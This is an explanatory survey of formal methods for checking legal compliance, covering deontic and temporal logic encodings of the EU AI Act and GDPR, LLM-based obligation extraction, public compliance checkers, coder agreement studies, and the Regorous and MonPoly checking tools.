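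So the ⊗ symbol does not belong in an encoding of Article 20. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Time and Compensation Mechanisms in Checking Legal Compliance*, say only that fulfilling a reparative duty is legally acceptable "in many cases", and Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, allows in a footnote for duties that look like compensation but do not legally compensate. Two separate rules fit the Act better:

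- HighRisk ⇒ O Conform
- HighRisk, ReasonToDoubt ⇒ O Correct

ReasonToDoubt is the trigger in the European Commission's text, whether or not the system in fact conforms. Four combinations are possible:

| | Provider has reason to think the system does not conform | Provider has no such reason |
|---|---|---|
| **System conforms** | No breach of the duty to conform, but Article 20 applies | No breach, and no duty to correct |
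| **System does not conform** | Breach, and a duty to correct | Breach, but no duty to correct yet |

In the top left cell, the provider has a duty under Article 20 although it has not broken the duty to conform. If the system turns out to conform, no corrective action may be "necessary". Strictly speaking, Article 20 is therefore a contrary-to-duty obligation only in the bottom left cell. Lawniczak lists the provider's belief as a separate problem for formalisation, but the version of the puzzle built on Article 20 leaves that belief out.

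### The dispute over temporal logic

Many tools for checking sequences of events use temporal logic, which has no operators for duties at all. Linear temporal logic, the standard version, describes a run, meaning one possible course of events without an end. It has an operator □ for "always from now on" and ◇ for "at some point from now on", which many authors write as G and F. Governatori argues that this logic may be unsuitable for legal norms, and makes the case with an invented Privacy Act of three sections:

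1. Collecting personal information is forbidden unless a court order authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

The Act defines personal and medical information so that they don't overlap. Let A stand for collecting personal information, B for destroying it unread, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information. The verdicts should then be:

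| Situation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Court order (C) | Compliant |
| No court order, and no collection of either kind (¬C, ¬A, ¬D) | Compliant |
| No court order, personal information collected and then destroyed unread, no medical information (¬C, A, B, ¬D) | Weakly compliant |
| No court order, personal information collected and not destroyed (¬C, A, ¬B) | Violation |
| No court order, medical information collected (¬C, D) | Violation |

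Suppose an organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information on Monday and destroys the personal information unread on Tuesday. Destroying the personal information excuses the organisation for collecting it, but the organisation never had permission to do so, so under section 3 it wasn't allowed to collect medical information either. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

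To write the Act in temporal logic, Governatori treats a prohibition as "never happens" (□¬A). Deontic logic defines a permission as the absence of a prohibition, and the absence of "never happens" is "happens at some point" (◇A), so he uses that for permissions. This gives four formulas, in which ⊗ is a temporal version of the compensation symbol:

| Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without a court order, collecting personal information is forbidden, and destroying it unread compensates |
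| C → ◇A | With a court order, collecting personal information is permitted |
| □¬A → □¬D | If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information |
| ◇A → ◇D | If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information |

The organisation satisfies all four formulas. It destroyed the personal information after collecting it, so the compensation formula holds. It had no court order, so the court-order formula is true by default. The formula meant to forbid medical collection applies only if nobody ever collects personal information, and the organisation did collect some, so it doesn't apply. The last formula holds because medical collection took place. A checker would therefore pass conduct that every lawyer consulted considered illegal. *No Time for Compliance* (Governatori and Hashmi, 2015) uses a similar example to argue against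 checking business processes with temporal logic.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will happen at some point". Under the second formula, an organisation that obtained a court order and then decided not to collect anything would be in breach. They drop the operators for permission and prohibition and describe directly which runs the Act allows:

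| Kind of run | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | □(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)) |
| Weakly compliant | ◇(¬C ∧ A) ∧ □((¬C ∧ A) → ◇B) ∧ □(¬C → ¬D) |
| Violating | ◇(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬◇B))) |

A run is fully compliant if nobody ever collects information without a court order. It is weakly compliant if somebody collects personal information without an order at least once, but the information is destroyed every time and nobody collects medical information without an order. It is a violation if, at some moment without an order, somebody collects medical information or collects personal information that is never destroyed. Every run fits exactly one of the three formulas. The organisation collected medical information without an order on Monday, so its run is a violation, which matches the lawyers' conclusion.

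Linear temporal logic can therefore express the invented Act, and the paradox comes from one way of using the logic. Governatori had already conceded this, writing that the example counts against a particular formalisation, not against the logic itself. He adds that standard deontic logic has the same problem. If a compensated violation still counts as a legal situation, and "permitted" means "true in some legal situation", then the violation itself is permitted.

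His remaining objection is that a correct temporal specification is useless, because people must first work out which runs are legal and then write formulas to match. Amantea and colleagues, with Governatori among them, repeat the point and say that such a specification needs an "external oracle". The objection seems overstated. Alechina and colleagues read three sections and wrote three formulas that classify any run, including runs nobody has thought of, without listing the legal runs one by one. Defeasible rules also require somebody to interpret the statute.

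The objection is still partly right, because Section 3 makes one permission depend on another and the formulas don't record that dependence. Alechina and colleagues worked out by hand that only a court order permits the collection of personal information, and wrote ¬C wherever the Act refers to a lack of permission. If parliament now allowed collection with the person's consent, an encoder using defeasible logic would add one rule and one ranking, and the program would infer that medical collection is permitted too. In the temporal version, the encoder would have to replace C with "court order or consent" in all six places where it occurs in the three formulas.

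Until July 2026, only providers of high-risk systems could rely on the AI Act's permission to process sensitive data for detecting bias. Amendments then extended it, on similar conditions, to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An encoder using defeasible rules can add this change as one more permission that overrides the GDPR's prohibition. With temporal formulas, the encoder has to find and update every formula that depends on the old exception, and may miss one.

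An encoder could reduce the problem by defining a predicate "authorised", using it in all three formulas and changing only its definition when the law changes. A program could also generate the formulas from defeasible rules. Governatori himself sketches the basic step, which is to add the negation of each exception to the conditions of the rule it overrides. People would then maintain only the rules, which resemble the statute.

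Alechina and colleagues' formulas also have two gaps that matter for real logs. First, they set no deadline for the destruction, although the researchers acknowledge that real life would impose one. Two of the GDPR formulas could not be checked because they also lacked a deadline. Second, the formulas don't distinguish between people. If an organisation illegally collects data about Anna and then about Ben, and later destroys only Ben's, the run counts as weakly compliant because a destruction follows both collections. MFOTL, the logic that Arfelt and colleagues used, avoids both gaps.

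The choice of logic hardly matters for a provision as simple as the ban on emotion recognition. A single temporal formula is enough to express the rule that whenever an employer uses such a system on its staff, the purpose must be medical or safety-related. Defeasible rules are worth the extra effort when permissions depend on other permissions, when several laws apply to the same act, or when the legislature is likely to add exceptions.

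## Attempts to translate the EU AI Act into formal rules

The rules for emotion recognition and corrective action each cover one provision. Lawniczak and Christoph Benzmüller read the Act several times and listed the kinds of statement it contains, to find out what a logic for the whole Act would have to express. They then encoded samples in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof) in which users can define other logics, including deontic ones.

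| Kind of statement | Example from the Act | Result in Isabelle/HOL |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations, prohibitions and permissions | The bans in Article 5 | Worked |
| Contrary-to-duty obligations | Correcting a system that does not conform (Articles 16 and 20) | Worked in a dyadic logic |
| Duties tied to an actor | Providers must have a quality management system (Article 16) | Three attempts, all with problems |
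| Beliefs | "have reason to consider" (Article 20) | No experiment |
| Time | Importers must verify conformity before marketing a system (Article 23) | No experiment |
| Exceptions | Police use of real-time biometric identification (Article 5) | One example, in Lawniczak's thesis |
| Vagueness | "strictly necessary" (Article 5) | No experiment |

Two automated tools did most of the testing. Sledgehammer searches for a proof that a conclusion follows from the rules. Nitpick searches for a situation in which the rules are true but the conclusion is false, which would show that the conclusion does not follow. Nitpick can also show that the rules are consistent by finding a situation in which they are all true.

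In the thesis *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning* (2025), Lawniczak encoded three of the Article 5 bans and invented a system that one of them should cover. Sledgehammer proved that the system was prohibited. When Lawniczak left out some of the facts, Nitpick correctly found a counterexample. Lawniczak reports that the contrary-to-duty examples also worked in the dyadic logic, but that in standard deontic logic Sledgehammer derived a contradiction, as Chisholm's puzzle predicts.

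Duties tied to an actor were much harder. Under Article 36, if a notified body (an organisation that assesses AI systems) stops meeting its requirements, the authority that designated it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. One party breaks a duty and another party then acquires one, so a formula stating only that the designation ought to end would not identify who has to act. Lawniczak tried three ways of adding the actor:

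- An existing logic with an operator for "this agent sees to it that". Sledgehammer proved most of its axioms and Nitpick refuted none, but Nitpick found no situation in which all of them were true. The logic presumably has only infinite models, which would put them beyond Nitpick's reach, so the tools could not confirm that an encoding was consistent.
- The dyadic logic with a separate obligation operator for each type of actor. This handled contrary-to-duty obligations, but a duty always applied to a whole type, such as all providers, and could not be limited to some of them.
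- The dyadic logic with one operator that takes the actor as an input. This could express duties for narrower groups, but Nitpick found only models with a single possible situation. A contrary-to-duty obligation needs at least two, one in which the actor meets the first duty and one in which the actor breaks it.

The Act also combines these features within single sentences. Article 20, for example, places a duty on providers that depends on their beliefs, requires immediate action and applies to a failure to conform. Lawniczak's experiments combined only actors and contrary-to-duty obligations. But an auditor may not need all of these features together. A log records who did what, so a predicate such as "company c recalled system s at time t" identifies the actor without a special operator.

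The part that worked contains an error that the tools could not have found, because the rules are consistent and the proofs are valid. Article 5 bans social scoring by anyone, and the paper quotes it that way, but the rule in the appendix applies only when public authorities use the system or someone uses it on their behalf. That condition comes from the Commission's 2021 proposal and is not in the final Act. A private company that ran a social-scoring system would therefore pass. Similarly, the rule on exploiting vulnerable people covers age and disability but omits a person's "social or economic situation", which the final text added.

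### Extracting obligations with language models

Researchers at the University of Bologna automated an earlier step, which is to find the duties in the text. Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in EU Regulation?*, applied the open-weight language model Llama 3.3 70B to the AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Their system has four stages:

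1. A keyword search picks out sentences with words such as "shall", "must" or "has to".
2. The language model separates duties and prohibitions from other statements, such as definitions.
3. The model divides each duty into its parts: who owes it, what they must do, what the act concerns, to what standard, under which conditions and for whose benefit.
4. A program groups similar terms and links the results in a searchable graph, so that a user can look up everything a provider owes.

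The second stage is necessary because "shall" doesn't always impose a duty. For example, the Act's provision that its advisory board "shall be composed of one representative per Member State" creates an institution. The third stage often requires inference. Under Article 61, informed consent to a test "shall be dated and documented", but the article doesn't specify who must do this. The model's output was the provider or its legal representative.

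Four legal experts checked random samples of 30 sentences from each law. Two experts saw each sentence, and an answer counted as wrong if they disagreed about it.

| Accuracy | AI Act | DSA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting the sentences | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Who owes the duty | Over 99% | 95% | 74% |
| What they must do | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| To what standard | 89% | 74% | 61% |
| Under which conditions | 89% | 74% | 45% |

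The model probably did best on the AI Act because most of the examples in the prompts came from it. The figures are also uncertain because the samples are so small, and the 45 percent could be anywhere from 29 to 62 percent. The weakness on conditions still matters, because conditions, which here include exceptions, determine when a duty applies. A checker that gets them wrong will raise false alarms or miss violations.

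A follow-up on the AI Act alone, *Approaching the AI Act... with AI* (Galli, Dal Pont and colleagues, 2026), reports higher accuracy. On a sample of 60 sentences, accuracy was 93 percent for sorting and 97 percent for conditions. Both papers report 603 obligations among 729 candidate sentences, so the system probably had not changed. The scoring did change, with a fifth expert settling disagreements that would previously have counted as errors.

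Galli and colleagues also measured how far the experts agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was only 0.29 for sorting duties from other statements, and they conclude that this task is inherently subjective. For some other tasks, alpha was slightly negative although accuracy was at least 97 percent. They take this as a sign of systematic disagreement, which seems mistaken, because alpha can be low when nearly all ratings are the same. Suppose two experts rate 50 answers and disagree about one. They agree on 98 percent, but 99 of their 100 ratings are "correct", so chance alone would produce about as much agreement and alpha is zero. The same effect may have lowered alpha for sorting.

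Neither study measured how many duties the keyword search missed, although Galli and colleagues compared some provisions with the French and German versions and found no substantial omissions. The output also falls short of a set of rules because it doesn't record whether two requirements are joined by "and" or "or", has no separate field for deadlines, and leaves out contrary-to-duty obligations.

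The graph is more useful as a checklist. The European Commission has 146 of the extracted duties, more than any other party, and someone encoding the Act for a company can set those aside. The graph lists 93 duties for providers in general, 23 for providers of high-risk systems and 9 for providers of general-purpose models.

Encoders also need common names for the things their rules mention. An ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them, supplies these names. *DAOnt* (Leyva-Sánchez, Linde and colleagues, 2025) lists three that relate to the AI Act. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO, 2022) describes the risks of AI systems, VAIR (2023) is a vocabulary for risk assessments, and TAIR (2024) models clauses of the Act together with ISO standards. AIRO is older than the final Act, so its terms need to be checked against the current text. A shared vocabulary helps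 encoders use the same predicate for the same thing, but they still have to write the rules themselves.

### What public compliance checkers do

The AI Act compliance checkers available online are much simpler. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) collected 45 of them and studied 12 in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. One of the 12 had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and the other two analyse a model's documentation or its benchmark results. These 12 tools can suggest which duties a company may have, but they can't establish whether it has met them because none takes an event log as input.

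Tao and colleagues ran six invented cases through each of the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. The cases were emotion recognition at work, CV screening, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter and a model used only for research. On average, 65 percent of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may". Some hedging is appropriate, but the reports often did not specify which missing fact would resolve the uncertainty. Only four of the eight questionnaires stated whether the user was a provider or a deployer, so the other four could give users duties that did not apply to them.

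All 12 tools were uneven in the parts of the Act they covered:

| Article | Subject | Tools that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Banned practices | 10 |
| 6 | Which systems are high-risk | 10 |
| 9–15 | Requirements for high-risk systems | 4 or 5 for each article |
| 16 | Duties of providers of high-risk systems | 6 |
| 26 | Duties of deployers | 5 |
| 27 | Fundamental-rights assessment | 3 |
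| 49 | Registration | 3 |
| 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | 6 |

A tool can cover an article here without applying it correctly, and Tao and colleagues did not try to establish the right legal answer for every output. Some gaps also follow from a tool's purpose, since a questionnaire that only classifies systems ends once it gives the category.

They did find clear mistakes. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban concerns law enforcement in public places. A chatbot running on GPT-4o wrongly classified a high-risk system as prohibited, but classified it correctly when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot dropped a wrong answer after the user objected, so a user might also be able to talk it out of a correct one.

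Tao and colleagues warn that relying on these tools may create "a false sense of compliance". They found no tool that checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent, so a user who misunderstands "biometric identification" will get a report that describes their system wrongly, with no warning of the error. They recommend using the tools only for a first orientation.

### How far independent coders agree

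Researchers have tested whether two competent people who encode the same law separately produce rules that give the same answers, as they should if the law's meaning is plain. The results, which come from laws other than the EU AI Act, are discouraging.

In *Encoding legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic. In the first week they worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement, and their encodings were on average 4.27 percent similar. At the start of the second week they spent two hours agreeing on key terms, then worked alone again, and the similarity rose to 57.64 percent. The agreed terms may not explain the whole rise, because the second week covered different sections and the coders had more practice. But much of the original disagreement was probably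 about names. If two coders call the same condition "fair_dealing" and "dealing_is_fair", a program treats the terms as unrelated even though the coders read the law the same way.

Some of the remaining differences were real disagreements about the law, such as how to read an ambiguous sentence or whether a list is complete. Checking that the rules follow the coding language's conventions can't resolve such disagreements, so Witt and colleagues add a separate legal review based on how courts interpret statutes.

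Adding a lawyer to the team may not be enough either. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked them to write software that tells users how it applies to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, even those from the mixed teams, and they tended to present the law as stricter than it is. The participants did not notice the errors. Experienced bankruptcy lawyers might have done better than students, but programmers would have found the errors just as hard to see.

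Even a speed limit leaves programmers with choices about how to encode it. In an experiment by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues, described by the Oxford Uehiro Centre, 52 programmers separately wrote software to issue tickets from the recorded speed of a car on an hour-long commute. Robohub reported that even such simple rules required unexpected thought. For example, if the sensor takes a reading every second and the car stays over the limit for ten minutes, one program could count a single offence and another 600. A checker for AI logs faces the same choice whenever a prohibited state lasts for many entries.

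Witt and colleagues cite Australia's "robodebt" system as an example of the damage such errors can do. Legal errors encoded in the system led the government to demand repayment of hundreds of thousands of welfare debts that people did not owe. The resulting class action settled for more than A$1.8 billion.

### Testing an encoding

Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, propose a basic cycle for finding such errors. A coder writes the rules, describes invented cases in the same language, and compares the program's decision on each case with the one a person would make. If they differ, the coder reviews the encoding, and the cycle repeats until the number of errors is acceptably low.

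If the same person writes the rules and judges the cases, however, a misreading of the law will affect both and the test will pass. It is safer for lawyers who know the field to agree on the answers before anyone writes a rule. For the ban on social scoring, the cases could include these four:

| Invented case | Agreed answer under this ban | Result from Lawniczak's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A city scores residents' trustworthiness from their social media posts and denies housing to those with low scores | Prohibited | Prohibited |
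| A private landlord does the same | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| A city calculates the scores but never uses them against anyone | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| A bank refuses a loan to a customer who failed to repay its earlier loans | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |

The landlord's case reveals the error. The rule gives the right result for the bank, but only because it would clear any private bank, whatever the bank did. Cases are therefore most informative in pairs that differ by one fact, as the city and the landlord do. The set should also include cases with a missing fact, because coders often leave out what seems obvious to them. Cristani and colleagues give the example of a ban on running in a quiet area. A coder may assume that a person in a wheelchair isn't running, but the program can't use that fact unless somebody writes it down.

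The next check is for consistency. A model finder such as Nitpick can search for a situation in which all the rules hold. If it finds none, the rules may contradict each other, but the tool may also have run out of time or need an infinite model, so the coder has to investigate. The coder should also search, for each rule, for a situation in which it applies, because a rule whose conditions can never all be met is useless but causes no contradiction. It also helps to include a conclusion that should never follow from the rules. Lawniczak's file defines a predicate called "kill_everyone", apparently for this purpose.

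For important provisions, two people should agree on a glossary and then encode the text separately. They should compare the verdicts rather than the rules, because differently written rules can decide every case alike. They can run both sets of rules on the agreed cases and use a model finder to search for facts on which the verdicts differ. Each difference is either an encoding mistake or a question of interpretation for a lawyer. Double coding will not catch a mistake that both people make, which is another reason to have somebody else supply the agreed answers.

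Lawyers also need a way to review the formal rules. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, who worked on formulas for the GDPR, point out that legal experts are unlikely to know the notation. *Catala* (2021) describes a programming language that puts each piece of legal text next to the code that implements it, so that a lawyer and a programmer can review them together. In any language, every rule should record its article and paragraph, the exact wording and any interpretation the coder chose. Somebody must then compare the rule with the wording, because printing them together does not ensure that they match. Lawniczak's appendix, for example, prints the final text of Article 5 just before rules that depart from it. To find missing rules, a coder can take a list of extracted duties, like the one from Bologna, and confirm that each has either a rule or a recorded reason for leaving it out.

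Finally, every rule needs the dates on which it starts and stops applying. These dates can change before they arrive. Tao and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of the Act's remaining obligations, but the July amendments postponed the high-risk duties. After each amendment, the coder should change the affected rules, update the agreed answers and rerun every case. Some cases should differ only in their dates. For example, a provider that first sells a recruitment tool without technical documentation breaches Article 11 if it does so in January 2028, but not in September 2026. The coder must also keep the old rules, because an auditor in 2029 may need to judge what a company did in 2026.

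## Checking a planned process and a recorded log

Once the rules are finished, a program can check a process model or a log against them. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) describes Regorous, a checker designed mainly for process models. It uses defeasible rules with operators for duties, like the rules for the ban on emotion recognition. Somebody must also annotate each task in the model with its effects, the facts that become true or false when staff carry out the task.

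### How Regorous checks a process model

Regorous generates every run that the model allows and goes through each one task by task. After each task it does the following:

1. It updates the state of affairs by adding the task's effects and dropping any earlier fact that they contradict.
2. It applies the rules to the new state to find out which duties have come into force, and adds these to the duties carried over from earlier tasks.
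3. It marks each duty as fulfilled, violated or pending, and checks whether a later act has compensated for a violation.

Suppose an AI developer's safety framework has three rules:

- If an evaluation finds a serious risk, the company must mitigate it before release.
- The company must not release a version of a model that it has not evaluated.
- After an evaluation, a safety officer must approve the model before release. If nobody does, an outside review after the release makes up for it.

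In the company's process, staff evaluate the model, mitigate any serious risk, obtain approval and release the model. An urgent route skips the approval and adds an outside review at the end. If the evaluation finds a serious risk and staff take the urgent route, the check goes like this:

| Task | State afterwards | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Current version evaluated; serious risk | Mitigate: pending. Approve: pending |
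| Mitigate | Current version not evaluated; risk reduced | Mitigate: fulfilled. Approve: pending |
| Release | Unevaluated version released without approval | Release only evaluated versions: violated. Approve: violated, so an outside review is due |
| Outside review | Review complete | Approve: compensated. Release only evaluated versions: still violated |

The problem is that retraining to mitigate a risk produces a new version of the model, which the earlier evaluation doesn't cover, and the company is about to release that version. The normal route has the same flaw whenever staff have to mitigate a risk. The process allows four runs, and only the two without a serious risk comply. It is therefore partially compliant, meaning that at least one run complies, but not fully compliant, which would require every run to comply. The company could fix this by adding a second evaluation after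 the mitigation.

Regorous can find this flaw only if the annotations are right. If the person who annotated the mitigation had listed the reduced risk but forgotten the new version, all four runs would have passed.

In 2012 Governatori's team tested Regorous on the complaint-handling section of an Australian telecommunications code. They translated the section into 176 rules by hand. The company they worked with had no formal process models, so the team drew them up with its staff. Regorous found several places where existing practice would break the new code. The company already knew about some of these problems. Its analysts had missed others but agreed they were genuine.

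### Why checking every run is hard

The release process has only four runs because staff do everything in sequence and the model contains only two choices. Parallel tasks allow many more runs. If staff can do five tasks in any order, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, and ten tasks have 3,628,800. At a thousandth of a second per order, a program would take about an hour to check ten tasks and 41 years to check fifteen. Fixing part of the order greatly reduces the number. If the ten tasks form two parallel branches of five, each with a fixed sequence, only 252 orders remain.

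Loops also complicate the check because they can give a process infinitely many runs. If the second evaluation can send the model back for more mitigation, the number of rounds has no limit. Governatori writes in *A Short Introduction to the Regorous Compliance by Design Methodology* that the program unfolds each loop only once, so a rule that applied only after a third failed evaluation would never come into force during the check.

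Researchers have worked out how hard the problem is in several versions:

| Question | Type of process and rules | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does at least one run comply? | General case | NP-complete |
| Does every run comply? | General case | coNP-complete |
| Does every run comply? | A single duty that always applies, but whose content can combine several facts | coNP-complete |
| Does every run comply? | No loops, properly nested blocks, and duties whose trigger, content and deadline are each a single fact | Polynomial time |

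"NP-complete" means here that anyone can quickly confirm that a given run complies, but nobody knows a method that always finds such a run quickly in a large model. "coNP-complete" means the same for runs that violate the rules. "Polynomial time" means that the work grows at a manageable rate as the model gets larger. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) gives the result for a single duty, which shows that a check can be hard even when there are few rules.

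The last row of the table comes from *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020). Its method looks for the conditions that make a violation possible instead of listing every run. Suppose evaluation and approval are among ten parallel tasks, and evaluation must come first. Half of the 3,628,800 possible orders break the rule, but the program only has to detect that the process model allows approval before evaluation. It checks the smallest blocks of the process model first, then combines the results to check larger ones. The method excludes loops, so it could not handle a release process that repeats evaluation and mitigation until the AI model passes, unless somebody set a maximum number of rounds.

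Governatori reports that these limits did not seem to matter in pilot projects. The largest telecommunications process had 41 tasks, and checking it took about 40 seconds on a laptop. This is only weak evidence about how long checking would take for processes with many parallel tasks. The model's 12 decision points allow at most 6,144 combinations of choices if staff pass each point once, far fewer than the number of possible orders for ten parallel tasks.

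### Writing rules for a log

Checking a recorded log avoids this explosion because the events happened in only one order. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (Burattin, Maggi and Sperduti, 2015) gives a method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of traces and rules, and at worst quadratically overall. Its tests used artificial logs of up to 5 million events. But the advantage depends on the log recording the true order. If two servers' clocks disagree by a minute, an auditor may not be able to tell whether the approval or the release came first.

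Many rules for logs follow one of two patterns, which Zaki, Helal and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Checking of Timed Order Compliance Rules over Graph-encoded Event Logs*, call "response" and "precedes". In a response rule, one event requires another to follow, often by a deadline. In a precedes rule, an event may happen only if another happened before it. MFOTL can express both with a few operators, each of which is true or false at a given entry in the log:

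| Formula | True at an entry if |
|---|---|
| ONCE p | p is true at that entry or was true at an earlier one |
| p SINCE q | q was true at that entry or an earlier one, and p has been true at every entry after it |
| EVENTUALLY[0,30d] p | p is true at that entry or becomes true within the next 30 days |

With these operators, the deadline for access requests becomes a response rule:

- access_request(p) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,30d] grant_access(p)

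The requirement that a safety officer approve a model before release is a precedes rule:

- release(m) IMPLIES ONCE approve(m)

ONCE would be too weak for the rule about evaluations, because an evaluation from before the mitigation would satisfy it. SINCE solves the problem:

- release(m) IMPLIES (NOT modify(m) SINCE evaluate(m))

This formula requires that the model be evaluated before its release and not modified in between. Arfelt and colleagues use the same construction to check that a person who consented to the use of their data has not since withdrawn that consent.

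### How MonPoly finds violations

MonPoly is a program that checks logs against MFOTL formulas. As Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, explain, it searches for entries where the opposite of the rule is true. For access requests, the opposite is:

- access_request(p) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,30d] grant_access(p)

MonPoly reports every value of p that makes this formula true as a violation, with the date of the request. In the earlier log, the company answered case 17 on 20 March but never answered case 18. MonPoly can clear case 17 when it reads the answer, but it can't decide case 18 until it has read the log up to the deadline, 4 April.

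MonPoly's default setting could easily give an auditor the wrong result here. It adds an extra entry at the end of the log, dated as far in the future as the program allows, so the log is checked as if nothing happened after the last real entry. If the auditor checked this log on 20 March, MonPoly would report case 18 as a violation although the deadline had not passed. The auditor can switch the extra entry off, but then MonPoly would not report case 18 even on 30 April, because the last date in the log is 20 March. It is safer to switch it off and add an empty entry with the date of the audit.

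Another common mistake concerns variables. Suppose the log also names the officer who approved each model, and a coder writes:

- release(m) IMPLIES ONCE approve(x, m)

MonPoly takes a variable such as x to mean "for every x", so this formula requires everybody to have approved the model. The formula would also have infinitely many violations, one for each possible name that is not in the log, so MonPoly rejects it before reading any entries. The coder has to use the operator EXISTS to state that some x approved the model.

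MonPoly can also count and add. In an example from Basin and colleagues, customers may withdraw no more than $10,000 in 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, which is a violation. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60, which is allowed because the withdrawals are more than 30 days apart. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that control equipment, with a rule that an agent may operate a device no more than twice in six hours. On an invented log from a smart building, MonPoly checked 13 actions against other rules and flagged only the six violations. The test shows that the language can express such rules, but the log was too small and artificial to show how well the method works in practice.

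### Duties without a deadline

A rule is monitorable if a finite log can show that someone has violated it. The GDPR formula that requires a company to eventually delete data is not monitorable because it sets no deadline. Even if the log contains no deletion after ten years, the company could delete the data the next day, and the longer log would satisfy the rule.

Prohibitions have the opposite limitation, because a log can prove a violation but can't rule out a future one:

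| Rule | Can a finite log prove a violation? | Can it prove compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the data at some point | No | Yes, for each item, once the company deletes it |
| Never release an unevaluated version | Yes, as soon as the company does so | Only up to the date of the log |
| Answer each request within 30 days | Yes, once the 30 days have passed | Yes, for each request, once the company answers in time |

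MonPoly rejects formulas in which EVENTUALLY has no time limit. Its developers suggest inserting a limit later than the last date in the log, but warn that the new formula is generally not equivalent to the old one. With the new formula and default settings, MonPoly would report all data the company had not yet deleted, including data collected the day before. A limit that makes legal sense has to come from the law or an interpretation of it.

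A deadline is unnecessary if the process has a definite end. In *Monitoring the Internet Computer*, Basin, Dietiker and colleagues studied a network of more than 1,200 machines that jointly run applications. One of their rules requires a machine whose data has diverged from the others' to recover eventually. Because their tests of the network stopped, they could check whether every such machine had recovered by the last log entry, which they could not do for the live network because its log has no last entry.

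Checking a process model can resolve a question that a log leaves open. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues treat the final task of a process as the deadline for every duty still in force. If there is a duty to delete data and one route through the model ends without deleting it, the design fails, and a checker can find this without waiting for the process to run.

### Performance on large logs

The largest log that MonPoly's developers describe came from Google and contained more than 26 billion events over two years. They split it into slices and ran MonPoly on each slice separately.

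The Internet Computer was harder because its rules were more complicated and its engineers wanted results while the system was running. The network produces about 1,500 log entries a second. Basin and colleagues wrote eight rules, but four of them needed detailed entries that the live network does not record. They tested the other four on three hours of live logs, which contained 1.55 million relevant events:

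| Rule | Stored log | Live speed |
|---|---|---|
| No entries marked as errors or critical | Finished in under two hours | Kept up |
| No data centre with frequent unplanned reboots | Finished in under two hours | Kept up |
| No machine that logs unusually often or rarely compared with its group | Not finished after four hours | Fell behind after about 13 minutes |
| No connection attempts from outside a machine's group | Not finished after four hours | Fell behind immediately |

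All four rules ran on the same log, so the difference in speed came from the rules. The rule on unusual logging compares each machine with the median of its group and contains more than 1,000 logical operators when written out in full. The formulas for model releases are much shorter. Checking the two rules that kept up took about four thousandths of a second per event. At that speed, checking a year's record of 10,000 evaluations, approvals and releases would take about 40 seconds. Speed is more likely to matter for logs of what millions of AI agents do.

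Basin and colleagues also dropped several draft rules because the logs lacked the entries those rules needed. They found more kinds of genuine bugs while developing the rules than while running the final versions, which means much of the benefit came before the monitoring was in place.

### From detecting violations to preventing them

A log check finds a violation after it has happened, while a related kind of program, called an enforcer, prevents it. (Lawyers use "enforcement" for what the authorities do about a violation, but computer scientists use it for preventing one.) In *Enforcing the GDPR*, Hublet, Basin and Krstić extended the formulas by Arfelt and colleagues for this purpose. They divided events into those the enforcer can suppress, such as a use of personal data, those it can cause, such as an erasure, and those it can only observe, such as a person's request. A rule is enforceable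 if the enforcer can always prevent a violation by suppressing or causing events.

To prevent violations, an enforcer must make decisions that aren't needed to detect them, such as when to act. If a person asks a company to erase data within 30 days, the enforcer can erase it at once or wait until the deadline. Hublet and colleagues allow both but note that immediate erasure may be closer to the law's requirement to act "without undue delay". Waiting gives staff time to check whether an exception applies.

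They tested the enforcer on three small web applications: a microblog, a conference manager and a health-records system. Ordinary requests took less than 75 milliseconds, so users would barely notice the delay. In a public database of GDPR fines, 66 percent of the violations involve provisions that the system at least partly supports. They present this figure as a rough upper estimate of what the approach could cover. Security of processing, which appears in 22 percent of the violations, is outside the system's scope.

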